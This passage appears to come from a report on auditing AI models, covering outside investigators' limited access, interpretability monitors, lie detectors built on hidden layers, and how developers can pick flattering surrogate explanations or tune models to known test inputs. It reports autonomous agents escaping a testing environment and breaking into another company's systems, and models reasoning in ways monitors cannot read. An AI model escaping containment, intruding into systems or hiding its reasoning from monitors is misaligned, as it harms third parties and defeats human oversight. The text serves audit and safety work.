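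Outside investigators had little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model involved, so they could not have run even the output tests on it.

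Laboratories have begun to use internal evidence themselves. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to more immediate safety work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now helps investigate why models misbehaved in cybersecurity incidents and develops monitors that read internal values directly.

Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings support looking inside models, but they don't validate any particular account of what happens there. If a developer relies on such an account in a *safety case*,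 a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, an auditor should ask which interventions' effects the account predicted correctly and how the same method performed on a deliberately planted behaviour.

An auditor doesn't always need full access, and might ask for a single hidden layer if a developer refuses to provide all of them. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four open language models. Detectors that used only the text of the replies or their word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 examples. Detectors that also used one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100 examples, and further layers added little. However, detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds, so auditors need to test internal evidence on unfamiliar cases, just as they do surrogates.

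### Who should build the surrogate

In the lending example, the developer could have fitted one rule that uses nationality and another that doesn't, and shown the auditor only the second. Its 99% fidelity would still have been genuine. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations show how much freedom a developer can have in choosing which surrogate to present. An auditor should therefore treat the developer's surrogate as a hypothesis and independently fit others, including some that can use every sensitive input.

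The auditor should also choose the test inputs and keep them secret until the surrogate is final. A developer who knows them can train the model to behave well on those inputs in particular, or can adjust the surrogate until it passes, which invalidates the usual sampling bound. Auditors can also fool themselves by trying many surrogates and reporting the best. They can prevent this by writing down their predictions and pass marks before they query the model.

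The auditor still needs information from the developer, such as records of how people use the model and which situations are rare. The auditor can draw a random sample from those records, then add rare and deliberately altered cases. The measured fidelity depends on which cases are selected as well as on the surrogate. If the developer of the lending model had supplied only applications from citizens, the rule that ignores nationality would have had a fidelity of 100%.
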